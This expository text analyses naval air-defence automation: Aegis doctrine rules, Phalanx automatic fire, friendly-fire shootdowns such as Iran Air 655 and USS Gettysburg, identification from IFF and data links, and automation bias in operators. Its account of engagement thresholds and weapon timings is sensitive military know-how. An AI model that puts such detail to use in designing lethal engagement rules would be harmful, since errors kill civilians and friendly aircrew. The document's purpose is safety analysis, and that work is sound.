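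The crew sets each number in the rule by judging what it is willing to shoot. If it lowers the minimum speed to 150 metres per second to catch slower drones, the rule will also cover more ordinary aircraft. With a higher minimum, those drones get through unless a person deals with them. A captain who activates the rule accepts the risk of both errors while it is active, often before he knows what will fly past.

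The crew must know where its equipment is weak to choose the numbers well. The U.S. Department of Defense's *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for ships' technical manuals, requires one volume to help combat system personnel develop their ship's doctrine. The volume must describe what the system can and cannot do in manual, semi-automatic and automatic operation, for missions that include air defence and shore bombardment. Without this information, a captain might not know that his radar performs badly near a coastline, and might activate a rule there that he wrote for the open ocean.

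A Phalanx crew mainly decides when to switch the gun to automatic mode. In that mode, the gun's program determines what counts as a threat, so engineers have already made many of the choices that an Aegis crew writes into its doctrine. US policy exempts some defensive weapons of this kind from its senior-level review.

This arrangement is appealing partly because it is fast. The Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA) says Aegis has automation that "minimizes operator dependency". That is accurate for the seconds before a launch, but the ship depends on its operators as much as before, because it will fire on anything that fits the rules they set.

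### What the operator can still stop

The crew has the most control before the ship enters danger. The captain can leave a doctrine statement inactive, narrow its conditions or keep Phalanx in manual mode. If an automatic rule is active but no track matches it, operators can still withdraw it, for example because the ship's own helicopter is returning. Once a track matches, they have only the interval before the weapon fires to intervene.

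Phalanx has a manual override that lets the operator break off an engagement. To use it, the operator must notice the engagement, realise that it is a mistake and reach the control. If this takes three seconds and the gun opens fire after two, the operator can shorten the burst but not prevent it. Older versions of the gun fire 50 rounds a second. The current one can fire 75, which would empty its 1,550-round magazine in about 21 seconds.

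A guided missile can give the crew slightly more chance to change its mind after firing. In their final seconds of flight, some versions of the Navy's Standard missile home in on radar energy that the launching ship bounces off the target, so in principle the crew could make the missile miss by turning the beam away. A missile with its own active radar does not need the ship's beam, so the crew loses this option.

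A veto is useful only if the operator has enough time between the warning and the shot to notice, check and act. The TAO has 27 seconds against the 300-metre-per-second missile in the time budget, which is enough to veto an automatic shot but also enough to approve an ordinary one. He may have too little time for either against the 800-metre-per-second missile. The veto therefore works best in single engagements where it is hardly needed, because the TAO has time to approve the shot himself.

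Automatic firing is more useful when many tracks arrive together. If 12 missiles appear within a minute and the tactical action officer (TAO) needs 5 seconds to approve each shot, approvals will take up the whole minute. With automatic firing, the TAO could spend that minute looking for the one track that does not belong with the others, provided he is paying attention.

### Phalanx in service

On 25 February 1991, four American and British warships were shelling an island off Kuwait when Iraqi forces fired a Silkworm anti-ship missile from the shore. The battleship USS *Missouri* launched chaff, radar-reflecting material that decoys missiles. The chaff confused the Silkworm, which passed close behind the battleship before the British destroyer HMS *Gloucester* shot it down, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm*.

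The frigate USS *Jarrett* was two to three miles from the battleship *Missouri* with her Phalanx in automatic mode when the gun fired a short burst at the chaff. The *Missouri*'s former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit the battleship, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*. One went through a bulkhead and a guest berth, and there were no casualties. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* says the *Jarrett* was too far away to fire at the Silkworm. Both accounts can be right, since the department describes a burst at the chaff rather than the missile. The *Missouri*'s crew had also switched her four Phalanxes to automatic, but they did not fire.

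The department attributes the burst to a malfunction without identifying the fault. A malfunction is plausible because a gun built to stop fast missiles should have ignored chaff drifting with the wind. The gun may also have followed its program in a situation its designers had not expected. Either way, an operator on the *Jarrett* had almost no chance to intervene, since the gun could fire 50 rounds in the first second. A no-fire sector covering the *Missouri* would have prevented the hits whatever the cause, but it would have left a gap in the frigate's defences on that side.

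On 4 June 1996 the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* shot down an American A-6E Intruder attack aircraft during an exercise in the Pacific that tested how quickly the ship could respond. The aircraft was towing a target for the destroyer's Phalanx at 700 feet and 340 knots in clear weather. Both airmen ejected, and the *Yugiri* picked them up. A Japanese naval official at first suspected a mechanical problem, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996).

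The Japanese investigation blamed two officers instead. According to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996), it found that the gunnery officer had ordered fire before the ship contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, and it faulted the captain for failing to detect the mistake. The accident shows how much a person's order depends on what the machine has locked onto, since the gun hit the aircraft when the officer evidently meant it to hit the target. It is poor evidence that guns should never fire by themselves, because a person gave the order.

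The length of the tow cable affected how easily the crew could have avoided this. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* reports that American officials put the target about 2.5 miles behind the aircraft, while a Japanese official put the cable at 100 metres. At 340 knots, the target would have trailed the aircraft by about 23 seconds at the longer distance and about half a second at the shorter. A 23-second gap would have let the crew wait until the aircraft was clear before enabling the gun, but no timing procedure would have worked with half a second, and the exercise would have needed a longer cable.

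On 30 January 2024, the destroyer USS *Gravely* shot down a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile over the Red Sea without injuries or damage, according to CENTCOM (2024), the US military command for the Middle East. A senior defence official later confirmed in Navy Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) that the ship had used her Phalanx gun. CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea* reports that American destroyers had previously stopped such missiles at eight miles or more, and that this was the first time in the campaign that one had needed its Phalanx.

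Tollast (2024), in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, put the interception about 1.6 kilometres from the ship and the usual speed of Houthi cruise missiles at around 1,100 kilometres an hour. At that speed, the missile was about five seconds from the hull. An interception at eight miles (about 13 kilometres) would have left more than 40 seconds. It is reasonable to infer from this arithmetic, though not from an official account, that the gun was in automatic mode.

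The gun stopped the missile after the other layers of defence had failed or the crew had not used them. The official who spoke to Navy Times declined to explain why the ship had not stopped it earlier. Navies would need to know whether the crew decided too slowly or the first interceptor missed before drawing lessons about how to divide the work between operator and machine.

### The case for delegating, and the changed situation

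The strongest reason to delegate in advance is that the crew may not get the chance to decide during an attack. The usual example is the frigate USS *Stark*, which an Iraqi aircraft hit with two Exocet missiles in May 1987, killing 37 of her crew. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, the crew put the Phalanx in standby at about 9.08 p.m. A lookout reported an incoming missile to the CIC, but nobody told the TAO, and the missile hit at 9.09. The second hit 20 to 30 seconds later. In automatic mode, the gun would not have needed the lookout's report. It might still have missed, and leaving it in automatic in a busy stretch of the Gulf would also have carried risks.

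Delegation also lets a captain deliberate more carefully. He can discuss a rule with his officers and a lawyer beforehand, and test it against recorded traffic to see what it would have fired at. He has no time to do this when a missile is 20 kilometres away. The machine will also apply the rule in the same way at four in the morning, when the watch is tired.

Critics object that the situation can change after the crew sets the rule, and that the same rule can be accurate in one setting and badly wrong in another. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule matches 95% of hostile missiles and 1% of friendly flights. In a week with 20 missiles and 100 friendly flights, it will match about 19 missiles and 1 friendly aircraft, so 95% of its shots are correct. The ship then moves to an area where it meets 1 missile and 300 friendly flights. The rule will now match about 1 missile and 3 friendly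 aircraft, so only about a quarter of its shots are correct, even though the sensors work as well as before.

A person making each decision could take the new traffic into account. He might know that the carrier's aircraft are returning, or remember that a neighbouring ship has just announced a chaff launch. The rule may have no parameter for either fact.

But this comparison assumes that the person has a better picture than the people who wrote the rule, which isn't always true. In December 2024 the crew of the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* misidentified F/A-18 fighters from its own strike group over the Red Sea and fired two missiles at them within about a minute. The first destroyed its target. The second passed "one to two plane lengths behind the aircraft", its pilot said, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Defense-Aerospace's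 *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the first clear warning from outside the ship came from a legal officer, who noticed friendly symbols on a contact that others had treated as a cruise missile. A call of "Stop shooting at us" soon followed. The people who could see the error could not stop the shots in time.

The objection is a good reason to limit what a crew delegates, but it is not evidence that approving each shot is safer. The crew can give a rule an expiry time and a boundary on the chart. It can also require the TAO to reapprove the rule whenever friendly aircraft launch, another ship joins the formation or a sensor fails. Each reapproval takes time, and with too many of them the TAO would start approving out of habit. But he reapproves the rule minutes before he needs the weapon, when he can still ask questions. The approach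 is weakest when conditions change suddenly, as they did when the *Missouri* fired chaff during the attack.

The case for automatic fire is much weaker against slow missiles and aircraft at long range, because the crew often has time to question an identification and a mistake can kill the people aboard an aircraft. A sensible division would leave these targets to the TAO and reserve automatic fire for fast, close ones, although a large raid might force the TAO to delegate some of the slower ones to the machine as well.

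### Do levels help a designer?

Critics of the ten levels point out that the scale has only one dimension, so each step up gives more to the machine and less to the person. But a display that shows which evidence supports an identification adds automation and also gives the TAO more control. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

The scale is also hard to apply to a real gun. Phalanx in manual mode is at level 4 if using the trigger counts as the operator's own action, and at level 5 if it counts as approving the computer's. In automatic mode it is at level 6 when the operator has time to use the override and closer to level 7 when he does not, so the missile's speed can change the level even when the mode stays the same.

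A more serious problem for naval use is that the levels describe who decides at the moment of action, but not who set the conditions or when. A TAO who wrote a narrow rule ten minutes ago and one who inherited a broad rule from the previous deployment could both be at level 6. Engineers who study supervisory control describe the supervisor's work more fully, as planning, programming the automation, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. Writing a doctrine statement falls under planning and programming, while a veto is a form of intervention.

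Defenders of the model reply that it does more than rank levels of automation. Parasuraman and colleagues proposed that designers judge each combination of stage and level mainly by its effect on human performance, and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. A designer who followed this advice would have to test a proposed level with real operators. The human factors researcher David Kaber questioned how useful the model was for design. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, answered that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others could address some of Kaber's concerns. Wickens defends it as a model of trade-offs, in which a higher degree of automation generally helps while the system works but makes its failures harder to handle.

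Dividing an engagement into stages is useful early in a design because it shows engineers that they can automate identification without automating the decision to fire. Levels of automation are a convenient way to specify whether the system holds or fires if the operator doesn't respond. Neither is precise enough for a contract. A requirement for "level 6" on a naval gun would also need to specify the length of the veto period in seconds, the fastest missile for which the operator still has that time, and the circumstances in which the crew must renew their approval of automatic fire.

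## How operators identify contacts from networked sensors

A ship's radar shows where an aircraft is and how it is moving, but not who is flying it. Operators in the combat information centre (CIC) have to infer that from several kinds of evidence, and everyone who sees the track afterwards relies on their conclusion. American cruisers shot down an airliner in 1988 and a US Navy fighter in 2024 because their crews misidentified them.

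### The evidence for an identity

The first evidence operators get about a contact is its movement, which easily distinguishes a helicopter from a missile but not an airliner from a fighter. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) noted that an Airbus normally climbs at 350 to 370 knots, while Iranian F-14 fighters patrolled at 350 to 400. Radar operators on the cruiser that shot down the airliner could not judge an aircraft's size either. Altitude is more useful. The inquiry considered a crew unlikely to treat an aircraft above 25,000 feet as a threat, but every airliner has to climb through lower altitudes first.

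Identification friend or foe (IFF) transponders reply to challenges in several modes. Modes 1, 2, 4 and the newer, encrypted Mode 5 are military, while civilian and military aircraft both use Mode 3. A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence of a friend, but silence is weaker evidence of an enemy, because transponders fail and ships miss replies. A silent transponder probably contributed to an American Patriot battery shooting down a British Tornado in 2003.

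A radar emission can reveal an aircraft's type, but the lack of a detected emission does not rule out a fighter, which can fly with its radar off, or an airliner. The Airbus in the 1988 case carried a weather radar that receivers on the three American warships in the area could recognise, but none of the ships detected its signal.

Flight plans help operators identify aircraft that keep to them. In 1988, eighteen commercial routes covered at least half of the Persian Gulf's navigable waters, and at least 1,775 airline flights passed through Oman's control centre in one week. Iranian military aircraft sometimes followed the same routes, so flying inside an airway did not prove that an aircraft was civilian.

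The crew can also challenge an aircraft by radio. A reply may identify the aircraft, but a pilot who doesn't answer may be hostile, busy, tuned to another frequency or unaware that the warning is for him. A challenge can also create danger, as in June 1988, when a British Airways flight obeyed an American frigate's order to turn and nearly hit another airliner.

None of this evidence is conclusive, so operators have to combine it. Bayes' theorem gives a way to do so:

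odds that the aircraft is hostile = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence

A likelihood ratio is how often hostile aircraft produce a piece of evidence, divided by how often harmless ones do. In an example with invented figures, 1 in 20 unknown aircraft in an area is hostile, so the odds are 1 to 19. Hostile aircraft ignore radio warnings 90% of the time and airliners 60% of the time, a ratio of 1.5. An unanswered warning raises the probability that the aircraft is hostile only from 5% to about 7%. An operator then reports a military IFF code. If 60% of hostile aircraft produce this report, but only 2% of airliners do (through some error), the ratio is 30 and the probability rises to about 70%.

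The formula works only if the pieces of evidence are independent. If a second operator repeats the first one's report and the officer in charge counts it again, the probability rises to almost 99% without any new evidence. In a noisy compartment where everyone shares the same voice circuit, it is easy to mistake a repeated report for an independent one.

### How ships share and merge tracks

A data link exchanges tracks between ships and aircraft by radio, so a crew can follow aircraft beyond the reach of its own radar. American warships used Link 11 in 1988 and now rely mainly on Link 16. Link 16 also carries each participant's own position and identity. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* explains that the aircraft sends this information automatically. A friendly fighter can therefore appear as a friend on other units' screens even if nobody has challenged it.

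When two ships detect the same aircraft, software has to match their reports. A simple test compares the distance between the two reported positions with their combined error:

score = distance apart ÷ √(first ship's error² + second ship's error²)

If one ship's typical error is 0.3 nautical miles and the other's is 0.4, the combined error is 0.5. Software that merges any two reports separated by less than three times the combined error will merge reports up to 1.5 nautical miles apart. Real systems also compare course, speed, altitude and IFF codes, but the same trade-off applies.

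Duplicate tracks appear when the test for matching tracks is too strict or a ship has its own position wrong. A two-mile navigation error would put the same aircraft on the screen twice, perhaps once as a friend and once as an unknown. A looser test removes the duplicate but can merge two fighters flying a mile apart, so that one disappears from the screen.

Swapped tracks appear when aircraft cross or fly close together and the software continues each track with the wrong aircraft's radar returns. The symbols still move smoothly, but each aircraft now carries the other's identity. A track becomes stale when updates stop and the software keeps moving the symbol along its last known course. At 400 knots an aircraft covers almost seven nautical miles in a minute, so after a turn it may be miles from its symbol.

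Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) reduces some of these errors by sharing radar measurements between ships, whereas an ordinary link shares finished tracks. Each ship runs the same calculations on the same measurements, so they should all produce the same composite track. If one ship loses an aircraft behind an island, another ship's measurements keep the track going. The data can be precise enough for a ship to fire at a target that its own radar has not detected.

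Combining measurements also improves accuracy. If two measurements have independent errors of 0.3 and 0.4 miles, the best combined estimate has an error of 0.24 miles. But adding radars does little to establish identity. Measurements of an aircraft's position from four ships may agree to within a few hundred metres, yet operators still won't know whose aircraft it is unless the IFF replies and link messages attach correctly to the composite track. An incorrect identity can also spread to every ship on the network.

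### Iran Air 655: the recording and the reports

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the southern Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. The timetable in the ship's combat information center listed the flight, but the Airbus left 27 minutes late. The *Vincennes* detected it 47 miles away, flying towards the ship. Seven minutes later two of the cruiser's missiles hit it, killing about 290 people.

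About three minutes into the flight, the identification supervisor reported a Mode II code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Captain Will Rogers told the task force commander that he intended to fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. The commander, who had no usable real-time data link for checking the identification himself, agreed but told Rogers to issue a warning first.

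Rogers held his fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, partly because nobody had detected a fighter's radar. Shortly after the aircraft passed 15 miles, an operator known as the tactical information coordinator began reporting that it was descending. Rogers ordered the launch when it was about 10 miles away.

The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded its data on tape, so investigators could compare the reports with what the equipment had measured.

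| | Aegis data | Crew's reports or later recollections |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | Mode III, code 6760, throughout | Mode II, code 1100; Mode III, code 6675 |
| Altitude | Climbing; about 12,950 feet at launch | Descending; about 7,800 feet |
| Speed near launch | About 385 knots | About 445 knots |
| Position | Inside a 20-mile-wide airway, 3.4 miles from its centre | Off the airline route and moving into an attack position |

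The inquiry found a convincing explanation for the military code. The identification supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The range at which his IFF unit accepted replies did not follow the selected track. He had to move it by hand, and it stayed near the airport while the airliner flew away. Unusual atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals further than normal, so he probably received a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. The main combat system, which matched IFF replies to tracks, never held a Mode II code for the airliner.

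The reported descent is harder to explain. The inquiry suggested that the coordinator misread his display, or that he called out ranges and his listeners took them for altitudes. The second possibility fits the rate of descent the crew reported, 1,000 feet per mile. The coordinator was reporting about once a mile as the aircraft closed from 11 miles to 10 and then 9, and listeners could have heard those figures as thousands of feet. The 7,800 feet that several witnesses remembered was a real reading, but the aircraft reached that altitude 33 seconds after the missile struck, while it was falling.

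A change of track number may have added to the confusion. The *Vincennes* first reported the airliner over Link 11 as track 4474, and its number then changed to 4131. About two minutes before the launch, an operator called up 4474 for five seconds. By then the number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away that was flying at 448 knots, close to the speed some of the crew later gave for the airliner. The inquiry ruled out a link mix-up because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but this does not fully rule one out, since the reused number was 4474. The similar speeds may still be a coincidence, and the distant aircraft was at 11,900 feet, not 7,800.

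Some people on both ships suspected that the aircraft was an airliner. An officer on the *Vincennes* jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. Aboard the frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, operators read the airliner's civilian code and judged it a passenger flight. They said they told their tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. The frigate's captain also decided that the aircraft was no threat to his ship and turned his attention to another one. Link 11 could carry the track between the two ships, but the people watching it would have had to report their doubts by voice.

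The *Vincennes* sent nine warnings, but they did not help. Five went out on a military distress frequency. The other four gave a course, speed and position but did not make clear that they were meant for the Airbus pilot. The inquiry concluded that he was probably too busy after take-off to monitor the civilian distress channel.

### Stress, display or command

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, concluded that stress played a large part in the accident. He relied on a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who proposed that the coordinator had become convinced he was tracking an F-14 and had unconsciously distorted the data to fit, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The operators were under pressure. One of the cruiser's guns had jammed, and books and loose equipment fell around them as the ship heeled sharply in a turn at 30 knots. But the specialists arrived after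 the formal hearings had closed, and nobody can now test what the coordinator perceived. Confusion between range and altitude would explain much of the same evidence without assuming that he unconsciously distorted the data.

Stress also doesn't explain why nobody caught the mistake. Rogers followed the battle on large screens that could show a track's course, speed and label but not its live altitude. An officer had to look down at a small text readout on his own console to see that. The air defence officer beside Rogers could have checked the altitude in a moment, but he passed on the reports of a descent without doing so. One of the large screens also showed the 20-mile-wide airway as a single line, which made a normal flight path look like a deviation.

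Rogers had reorganised his watch for the Gulf by moving his most trusted air defence officer to the seat next to him. The officer also had to relay reports by radio, which left him less time to assess the aircraft. His replacement in the ship's usual air defence post was inexperienced and had not completed the formal qualification. The coordinator took over some of the leadership. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, said the change had removed a double check, but he thought Rogers could not reasonably have foreseen this.

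The senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Crist wrote that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal", and he issued the air defence officer a letter of censure. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it. He reasoned that the first report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision, and that even without the F-14 label the crew would have continued to treat the track as "unidentified assumed hostile". Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had the censure withdrawn on Crowe's recommendation.

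Crowe was right that correcting one report might not have changed the outcome, but he considered the errors one at a time. In the invented example above, an aircraft that didn't answer a warning had a 7% chance of being hostile. If climbing steadily is nine times as common among airliners as among attackers, seeing the aircraft climb steadily lowers that chance to below 1%. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the combat system's data.

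The errors also reached the public. Crowe first announced that the aircraft was diving and outside its normal corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* later contrasted both claims with the inquiry's findings. Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported from leaks that the inquiry faulted the operators and not Aegis. This is accurate about the sensors, but it separates the operators too sharply from the system they used. Crowe visited a mock-up of the system and recommended more human engineering of its displays, with the vital information on the large screen. A 1992 thesis listed by The Black Vault argued for studying organisation and context alongside stress.

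The inquiry recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the IFF unit follow the selected track. It also called for a common identification method in crowded airspace and suggested that some target drones in missile exercises imitate airliners. Carlucci expected changes to the displays and psychological testing of Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

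### The TADMUS experiments

The Navy also began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) to help crews avoid similar accidents through better displays and training. Its display designers based their work on how experienced people decide under pressure, rather than assuming that an officer lists every option, scores each one and chooses the best.

Researchers have described two ways an officer can make sense of a contact and decide what to do. In recognition-primed decision making, an experienced officer matches the situation to a familiar pattern, thinks of a response that usually fits, and imagines how it would work out. He looks for another response only if he foresees a problem. In explanation-based reasoning, he builds a story that accounts for the evidence and acts on it. Both methods are fast, but both can lead to the kind of mistake the *Vincennes*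 crew made. A fighter taking off during a gunboat attack was a familiar pattern, and once the crew had accepted that story, they interpreted a late airliner as part of it.

In *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, Hutchins and Kowalski described early results from a laboratory with six networked stations that simulated CIC consoles, including data from ten teams that ran air defence scenarios. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) reported in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* that the systems then in use served experienced officers poorly in baseline tests set in crowded coastal waters during peacekeeping operations. More experienced captains would therefore not have been a sufficient remedy.

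The prototype display had six modules that combined data an officer would otherwise have to collect and remember. One plotted a track's history, with its altitude as a rising or falling line. Another listed the evidence for and against each explanation of what the aircraft was doing, and a third showed which responses were due and when. On the *Vincennes*, the track history would have shown a steady climb while the coordinator was reporting a descent. The evidence list could have shown that the F-14 identification was based on a single brief IFF reply.

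Researchers in the programme later reported that the display and the training each improved performance under stress, and they studied the two together in the programme's last two years. These results support the design, but they came from the programme that created it and from simulations on personal computers. Laboratory experiments could not show how often a crew would shoot at the wrong aircraft, because such mistakes are rare.

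### USS *Gettysburg*

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at two F/A-18s in the Red Sea. The first had been refuelling other aircraft and was approaching the carrier *Harry S. Truman* shortly before 2 a.m. when the cruiser's crew mistook it for a Houthi cruise missile and shot it down. Both airmen ejected safely. The Houthis had been attacking the strike group with drones and missiles that night, hours after the group's first strikes on Yemen.

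Unlike the *Vincennes*, the *Gettysburg* had faulty equipment. Link 16 had degraded noticeably over several weeks, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Task & Purpose reports that investigators also found deficiencies in the IFF equipment and in the system that carries friendly positions and identities. The War Zone lists intermittent IFF faults, including stale returns, missing Mode 5 replies and a failure to match IFF data to CEC tracks. The ship could therefore have a good radar track of a friendly aircraft without the data identifying it as friendly.

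The cruiser's crew had less help than usual from other sensors. They had reduced the ship's main radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. An E-2D radar aircraft overhead was having problems with its radar.

The most serious failure was that the watch team did not know about the IFF fault. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch had changed while the fighters were returning, and that the new operators saw them as unknown contacts. Suppose, with invented figures, that friendly aircraft answer IFF 98% of the time and hostile missiles never do. A missile is then 50 times as likely as a friendly aircraft to be silent. If the ship's IFF has stopped working, every contact appears silent, so silence is no longer evidence of identity. An operator who has not heard about the fault will still treat it as strong evidence.

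The crew had other information that could have corrected the mistake. The Washington Times mentions "multiple data points" that should have identified the aircraft as friendly. People called for the ship to cease fire, but the CIC team ignored the calls or did not hear them.

The cruiser was responsible for the strike group's air defence but had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the group. It had rejoined just days earlier and had taken no part in planning that night's strikes, so its crew had little opportunity to learn when the carrier's aircraft would return and by what route. In its summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the Navy blames a lack of integrated training, of cohesion across the group and of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser. Forceful backup means that subordinates speak up, and keep speaking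 up, when they think a senior is making a mistake. Fatigue may also have contributed, according to an account carried by Ubirata Online.

Investigators still held the captain responsible. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that they found his decision neither "reasonable" nor "prudent" given the information he had. They also concluded that he had low situation awareness, that his team could not help him regain it, and that people at several levels could have prevented the shootdown.

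The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives. After the loss of one aircraft exposed the IFF problem, the Navy found it on other types of ship as well. The spending shows that the Navy took the faults seriously, but does not establish that the repairs work.

### What a better display could have prevented

The table matches the main faults in the two cases to the most direct remedy.

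| Ship | Fault | Most direct remedy |
|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes* | Senior officers did not notice that the aircraft was climbing | Altitude trend on the large screen |
| *Vincennes* | An IFF reply from the airport went to the wrong track | IFF unit that follows the selected track |
| *Vincennes* | An inexperienced officer held a key post | Training and watch assignments |
| *Gettysburg* | New operators did not know that IFF had failed | Fault warning on the display, and a proper handover |
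| *Gettysburg* | Link 16 repeatedly dropped out | Repairs to the network and its software |
| *Gettysburg* | The crew had little practice with the strike group | Time together at sea |
| *Gettysburg* | Calls to cease fire had no effect | Team training and clear voice procedures |

Better displays would have helped the *Vincennes* most, because the correct altitude and IFF code were already in the ship's computers. If a display had shown both to Rogers and his air defence officer, they would have had a good chance of noticing the contradiction. Rogers might still have made the same decision, since he was also watching the gunboats and had less than a minute to decide once the aircraft was within about 10 miles.

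On the *Gettysburg*, displaying the same data more clearly might have made the error more convincing. The fighters would still have appeared as unknown contacts. A display that warned that IFF was unreliable and marked each identity that depended on it would have helped, but the crew would still have needed to know the carrier's flying schedule and trust the people telling them to stop.

It is hard to tell how much fatigue contributed to either accident. Crist listed it among the likely causes of the coordinator's behaviour in 1988, and the research on three-section watches described in the U.S. Naval Institute article makes it plausible on any ship that has been ready to fight for weeks. But no measurement shows whether a rested crew would have made the same mistake. Navies have enough reason to let crews sleep even though fatigue is not a proven cause of these accidents.

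The Navy also judged the two captains by different standards. Fogarty and the officers who reviewed his work judged Rogers on what his crew had told him, and concluded that he had acted sensibly. The *Gettysburg* investigators judged that ship's captain against the "totality of information available" to him. Rogers would have fared worse under that standard, because the consoles around him showed the aircraft's true altitude. The later standard gives a captain more reason to insist on working equipment and a team that checks its own reports, but it is fair only if he can find the right information in time.

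### AI aids for identification

The US targeting doctrine of April 2026 describes a larger future role for AI. An AI identification aid would work much like the Bayesian calculation above, but with many more inputs and for hundreds of tracks at once. It could compare a track with airline schedules, past traffic and the launch times of friendly aircraft, and would be just as thorough during a gunboat attack.

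Such an aid would probably have helped Rogers. It would have received an accurate altitude, a civilian code and a position inside an airway, and it could have marked the Mode II report as a single unmatched reply. The timetable would have been further evidence that the aircraft was an airliner if the software had allowed for a half-hour delay.

The *Gettysburg* incident would be harder for a model to handle. A model trained on data from working equipment would learn that friendly aircraft nearly always answer IFF interrogations, and would make the same mistake as the watch team. It would need the condition of each sensor and link as an input, and training examples in which sensors and links fail. It might then have detected the fault before the crew did, because the aircraft around a carrier are very unlikely to all lose their transponders at once.

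Developers should therefore test any proposed aid on replays of both shootdowns, and count how often it labels a friendly or civilian aircraft hostile when IFF, the data link or a radar has failed. High average accuracy on ordinary traffic would be weak evidence that the aid avoids this error, because most of that traffic is easy to identify. The aid should also be able to return "unknown" and list the evidence needed to identify the contact. An officer with 30 seconds left could then call the carrier and ask whether its aircraft were returning.

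## What supervising automation does to attention, trust and judgment

An identification aid can return "unknown", but this helps only if the officer still doubts its other answers, and he has little reason to doubt software that is nearly always right. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the problem in process plants and aircraft. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate everything they can and leave people the tasks they do not know how to automate. Operators then mostly watch the machine and take over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that people do both badly.

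Her short paper argues from other researchers' studies and reports no new experiment. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) examined case studies from three fields to identify where the same ironies persisted.

### Attention on a quiet watch

Vigilance is the ability to keep attending to a display on which little happens. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and respond when it occasionally jumped twice as far as usual. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in the later half-hours.

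Psychologists give two explanations for the decline. Watching closely tires people, and after a long time without a signal they stop expecting one and dismiss faint signals as noise. Bainbridge, citing Mackworth, says that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective attention of this kind for more than about half an hour. This is a little stronger than Mackworth's results, since his watchers still caught nearly three-quarters of the jumps, but missing about a quarter of incoming missiles would be a serious problem for a ship.

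The decline in vigilance applies more to an operator on a quiet night patrol than to one who is identifying a new track every few minutes. Mackworth found that alternating half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest prevented most of the decline. On a ship with a small crew, this rotation would require a second person who is qualified for the position and free to take it.

Bainbridge proposes using an alarm to detect rare events. The operator then has to notice when the alarm has stopped working, which happens even more rarely. Supervisors have traditionally made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but she points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

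### Complacency

Operators who are alert and busy can also miss failures through complacency, a drop in checking that follows good experience with a machine. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked students to steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while software watched the engine gauges. The software sometimes missed faults, which the students were supposed to catch. They caught about a third of these faults when the software's reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it rose and fell during the session. Students who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all of them.

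The students had evidently moved their attention to the tasks that seemed to need it. A tactical action officer (TAO) does the same when he stops checking the identification of every track so that he can follow a gunboat. Neville Moray, who studied how operators monitor machines, objected that this may be rational. If an aid mislabels one track in 1,000 and each check takes 20 seconds, an officer who checks everything spends about five and a half hours for each error he finds. A missed failure therefore does not by itself show that an operator was careless, and telling crews to be more careful will not do much, because they have no time for more checks.

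### Following the aid against the evidence

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid when other evidence shows it is wrong, or to fail to notice or act on a problem because the aid did not flag it. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) call the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission. They take the distinction from Mary Cummings, a former Navy pilot who studies how people control automated systems.

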